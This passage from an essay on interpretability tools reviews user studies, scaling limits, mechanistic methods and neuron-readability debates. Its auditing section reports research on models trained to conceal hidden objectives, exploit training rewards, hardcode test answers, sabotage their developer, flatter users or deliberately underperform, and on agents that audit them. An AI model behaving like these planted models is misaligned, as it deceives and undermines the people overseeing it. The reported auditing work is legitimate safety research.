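In 2026 an independent group in Karlsruhe separated the two. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, gave 64 technical and engineering students half an hour to work out how a classifier used five numbers, labeled A to E, to reach a yes-or-no result. All of them could pick from ten cases and ask as often as they liked for slightly altered versions that would reverse the result. One group worked with fixed settings. For the second, the program varied the settings at random. The third used sliders to decide which numbers the program should change or leave alone. The averages were as follows:

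| Measure | Fixed settings | Random settings | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of exploration | 62.55 | 98.62 | 124.14 |
| Quiz score (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings but did no better on the quiz. They also found the work harder and felt they understood less. Each group had only about 21 people, and the published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 quiz points to a gain of about 0.6. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

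I don't think this result counts heavily against Strobelt. Even the group with fixed settings could choose cases and ask for new examples, so nobody was limited to a static picture. The problem was also simple, and most students did well under all three conditions. They were beginners working with meaningless letters, with no prior knowledge that might suggest a hypothesis, and Kölmel and colleagues note that sliders may only be useful to someone who already has one to test.

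The result casts doubt on earlier, more favorable trials. In a 2019 online experiment with about 200 people, some participants could change an applicant's details and see how a university admissions algorithm responded, while others browsed a fixed set of profiles. The interactive groups answered about two more questions out of twelve correctly and took nearly five minutes longer. But people who can enter any applicant also see more of the algorithm's behavior. Kölmel and colleagues argue that this extra information, rather than the control itself, may explain such gains.

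The distinction may not matter much to someone choosing a tool, because a what-if test is meant to answer the user's own questions. But it does matter for the broader claim that people understand a model better because they steer the exploration themselves. If their understanding improves because they see extra examples, a program could choose good ones for them.

Other trials that Kölmel and colleagues review had mixed results. Bove and colleagues found in 2022 that an interactive display of an insurance model made users more satisfied but did not improve their understanding. Liu and colleagues found in 2021 that people with interactive explanations did no better than the AI alone, yet rated the AI's help more highly for some models. Users can also underrate a tool's help. Only 42.1% of the GLTR students said the display had made them more accurate, although the class improved by 18 points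 overall. The ratings for RELIC, LLM Analyzer and Diffusion Explainer are therefore weak evidence of what their users learned.

Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they worked with two common interpretability tools. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The tools were established software, so a display's makers can't assume that even technically trained users will read it as intended.

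### Visitors and users

The public versions of these tools attracted a lot of attention. LSTMVis had about 5,600 visitors in its first week and 19,500 page views after 300 days. Seq2Seq-Vis had 5,500 page views in two months. GLTR's demo had 30,000 page views in its first month, and the accompanying blog post had another 21,000. Diffusion Explainer has had more than 10,300 users in 124 countries.

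A page view doesn't show whether the visitor left after five seconds or found a fault in their own model. The numbers also reflect publicity. The LSTMVis team promoted its tool on Twitter and Reddit and invited popular blogs to write about it, and 49% of the first week's traffic came through social media. GLTR appeared when machine-written text was in the news, and many news websites contacted its makers.

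Reuse by other researchers is better evidence, because it takes effort. Strobelt and colleagues report that one group used LSTMVis to examine a model of business processes and another used it to study vague language in privacy policies. More than 95 people copied the code to make their own changes. This shows that specialists thought the tool was worth their time, but not that it led them to correct conclusions.

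The LSTMVis team also reported that only 10% of its visitors tried the online demo. Most of those who did loaded the datasets from the explanatory video, often to reproduce its examples, and explored no further. They seem to have started from the team's hunches rather than their own.

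## Very large models: the limits of visual inspection, and mechanistic and automated methods

Most of the networks in these studies were small by current standards, so an obvious objection is that the tools won't carry over to the largest models. This objection covers three problems: too many values to draw, too many examples to read, and no access to the internals of closed models.

Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMVis becomes hard to read as a whole above 500 hidden states, and their own language model already had 650. By comparison, each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model far from the largest, uses 4,096 neurons for every word or piece of a word. The LSTMVis team had tried two natural remedies, starting from an overview and filtering the values automatically, but dropped both. Brath and colleagues concede that large models challenge the "visual and interaction scalability"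 of any such system. They ask how a display could summarize attention across ever more layers, but do not answer the question.

Even a perfect visualization of one input covers only that input, and researchers have limited time to inspect others. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that checking a new model for unwanted behavior takes a lot of researchers' time, and that people working without automated help may not keep up with the pace of new models.

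The lack of access mainly affects people outside the company that developed the model. They cannot load a closed model into exBERT, because exBERT needs the attention weights and internal representations. Brath and colleagues add that running a model is very costly even when its developer releases the weights.

### What mechanistic researchers accept as proof

Mechanistic interpretability also starts from a model's internals, but its practitioners want to describe the computation itself. According to Anthropic (2025), researchers first identify features, the interpretable building blocks that a model uses, and then describe the circuits through which these features interact.

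The company's attribution graphs show such a circuit for a single prompt. To obtain the features, researchers train a second network to imitate the model's layers, using units that are mostly inactive and easier to label. Each active feature becomes a node in the graph. The line from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active feature s is and w(s→t) is the weight of its direct path to t on that prompt. The program then removes the nodes and lines that matter least to the output.

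People explore the result on an interactive display, where they click on a node to see the passages that activate it most strongly and group nodes that seem to mean the same thing. This is close to what exBERT's users did in 2019, and the warning about top-matching examples applies too. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organizations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method. Mechanistic researchers still use interactive visualization, but for one stage of the work.

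The methods differ more in how researchers test their interpretations. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, researchers ask the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph suggests that the model first arrives at "Texas" and then at "Austin". To test this, they replace the Texas features with California ones, and the answer changes to "Sacramento". The LSTMVis team did not run this kind of test on its noun phrase states. Users of Seq2Seq-Vis can choose to intervene, but a claim about a circuit is hard to defend without an intervention.

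A successful swap shows that the features influence the answer, but the graph may omit other influences, and Anthropic warns that parts of it may be artifacts of the tools. Better evidence about one circuit also doesn't solve the shortage of human readers, because the graphs are slow to read. In March 2025, reading the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. If 50 words took three hours and the effort grew only in proportion to length, a 5,000-word chain of reasoning would take 300 hours.

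Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favors research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

### Whether single neurons have a meaning

Strobelt's group had found that single hidden states rarely mean much in text. But when the group trained a network on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, some single states switched on at the start of a familiar progression and stayed on until it resolved.

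Anthropic (2023) also considered neurons a poor basis for understanding a network, because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore train a second network to separate the concepts.

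In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Almost no neurons in Inception v1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata puts the share at 99–100% with later improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data.

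In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested language models at Anthropic, looking at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron in a transformer adds one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activity, to the model's running representation. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

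One neuron in their study promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have little in common, and an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. LSTMVis would also miss this effect, since it matches passages by which states are active. A unit may have a consistent effect even when the inputs that activate it seem unrelated.

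The 2026 findings don't overturn the LSTMVis observation, because the units do different jobs and there is no reason to expect them to be equally readable. The hidden states in LSTMVis are a memory that the network updates at every word. A transformer's neuron is a step in the computation that adds to a similar running record.

Even if every neuron were readable, there could still be too many to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published an atlas of neurons for people to explore, together with evidence that only a few matter at a time. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, they could keep the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons per layer in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and switch off the rest, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In the same post, inneratom-ai applies that error limit to 23 open models.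 In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number grows about twentyfold. Someone reading neurons one by one would therefore have more to read in a larger model.

Other researchers doubt the larger claim. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and wants researchers to test explanations of neurons with experiments "at agentic scale", meaning experiments run by AI agents.

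### Audits with a planted fault

Published case studies can't show how often a method misses a fault, because nobody knows how many faults a real model has. In an auditing game, researchers get around this by planting a fault for auditors to find. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way training scores its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

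Anthropic then gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. The agent found the objective in 13% of its runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, as human users of displays also do. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Three successes in four attempts don't establish that people are better, because they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The agent also had an advantage, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing it.

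Two other agents were more specialized. One wrote tests for a behavior that a researcher had specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behavior from one without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model and brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person still had to read the suspicious transcripts.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained each of 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user or quietly favoring Russia's interests, into four versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, for 56 models in total. Half learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run,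 and the run counted as a success if one was correct.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the answer already filled in | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

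Filling in the start of an answer is a what-if test much like forcing "dark" in Seq2Seq-Vis, except that a program runs it on many prompts at once. A helper model wrote the prompts for the three best tools. Without the helper, these tools were no better than ordinary chat. The agent often didn't use them, or filled in words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

Tools that use the model's internals did less well. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with them. Anthropic had found interpretability tools essential in the earlier game. The kind of model may explain the difference, since Marks and colleagues had also used documents to plant their model's objective.

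Sheshadri and colleagues filtered the raw internal data in several stages because it was "too long and noisy" for the agent. Automated agents, like people, can therefore have difficulty reading a model's internals.

The most interesting failures for Strobelt's argument happened even though the tools had produced useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. A tool that looks for features found one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent investigating the model asked generic coding questions and missed the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that an agent can easily check whether the evidence fits a hypothesis, but struggles to think of the right hypothesis among so many candidates.

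Brath and colleagues wanted a person at the screen for this step. Their claim about automation is too strong for at least some audits, since the agents found a third to more than half of the planted behaviors without a person steering. But no people took part in AuditBench, so it can't show whether someone looking at the same clue would have thought of the hardcoded tests. Giving people and agents the same tool outputs, with and without an interactive display, would answer that.

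A person and an agent can also work together. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that one such pair identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would label all five correctly once in 32 tries. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, so this test was easier than the others.

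All these faults are artificial. Training a model on one narrow behavior may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by itself, so success rates could be lower on real faults.

### Working from prompts and outputs

For closed models, Brath and colleagues propose interactive what-if tests, which only require sending a prompt and reading the answer. AuditBench gives this approach some support, because its three best tools don't look inside the model. But two of them require control over the conversation format, which companies don't always give to outside users.

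Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which prompts and answers weren't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Lindsey expects auditing from outputs to get harder because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. A what-if test can still show that an answer changes, but it reveals less about why when the intermediate steps aren't written out.

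*ICX360*, a toolkit by Wei, Luss and colleagues, including Strobelt (2025), automates what-if tests on prompts. One method removes parts of the input and measures how much the output changes. To save time on long prompts, it scores whole sentences first and then breaks up only some of them. Another method searches for a small edit that would produce a different kind of answer, such as one that contradicts the original. Both can work with a model that returns only text, but a third method needs access to the model's internal calculations.

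The toolkit also tests its own explanations by removing parts of the prompt in order of their supposed importance and measuring the effect on the output. If removing the "important" parts changes little, the explanation is wrong. ICX360 is a programming library rather than an interactive display. It leaves out mechanistic explanations because it explains outputs only in terms of the input.

The remaining problem, too many examples to read, calls for a summary of many results at once. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, again including Strobelt, combine a model's probabilities with a hierarchy of concepts that people have already agreed on. The probability of "artist", for instance, is the sum of the probabilities of all the kinds of artist below it. The method then measures how much of the model's uncertainty disappears one level up:

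abstraction match = H(specific concepts) − H(general concepts)

H is the entropy, the measure of uncertainty that GLTR also charts. If an image model gives three classes probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, the entropy is about 0.95. If all three classes are trees, the entropy falls to zero at the next level and the match is 0.95, so the model's uncertainty is only about the species. If the classes belong to three unrelated groups, the entropy stays the same and the match is zero, which suggests a more serious confusion.

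An interactive display combines such results across a dataset and lets the user select a concept to see the cases behind it. In one image model, nearly half of all decisions involved either no confusion or confusion within a single general concept, but these decisions accounted for only 18% of the mistakes. Most of the model's mistakes were therefore not harmless mix-ups between similar things. A user looking at one image at a time would have struggled to discover this.

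Four medical coding experts used the display to examine 3,372 sets of diagnosis and procedure codes from hospital records. Boggust and colleagues say that reading every clinical note would have been infeasible. The experts noticed that "unspecified" codes appeared too often in the records, which could teach a model to overuse them too. The World Health Organization had already made its codes more specific in a later revision, which supports the finding. But the overuse is a fault in the data, and this part of the study didn't examine a model.

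The study involved seven experts and didn't compare the display with other methods. Its language models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all from 2019 or earlier, though the calculation doesn't depend on a model's size. The calculation does need a suitable hierarchy and output probabilities, which a closed model may not provide. The choice of hierarchy matters most for auditing, because it determines which confusions look suspicious. The method also can't show much about a confident model, since there is little uncertainty to analyze. Boggust and colleagues suggest extracting concepts from the model's internals instead, drawing on mechanistic methods.

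Strobelt has also recently worked on ways to depend less on very large models. In the March 2026 interview with Möbius, Strobelt describes breaking the tasks of these models into smaller programs that can run on a laptop, and asks how to rewrite code so that chance plays a smaller part and someone can verify the result. These remarks are about software design rather than visualization, but if a person or program can check the result of each step, finding the step that failed may not require looking inside a model.
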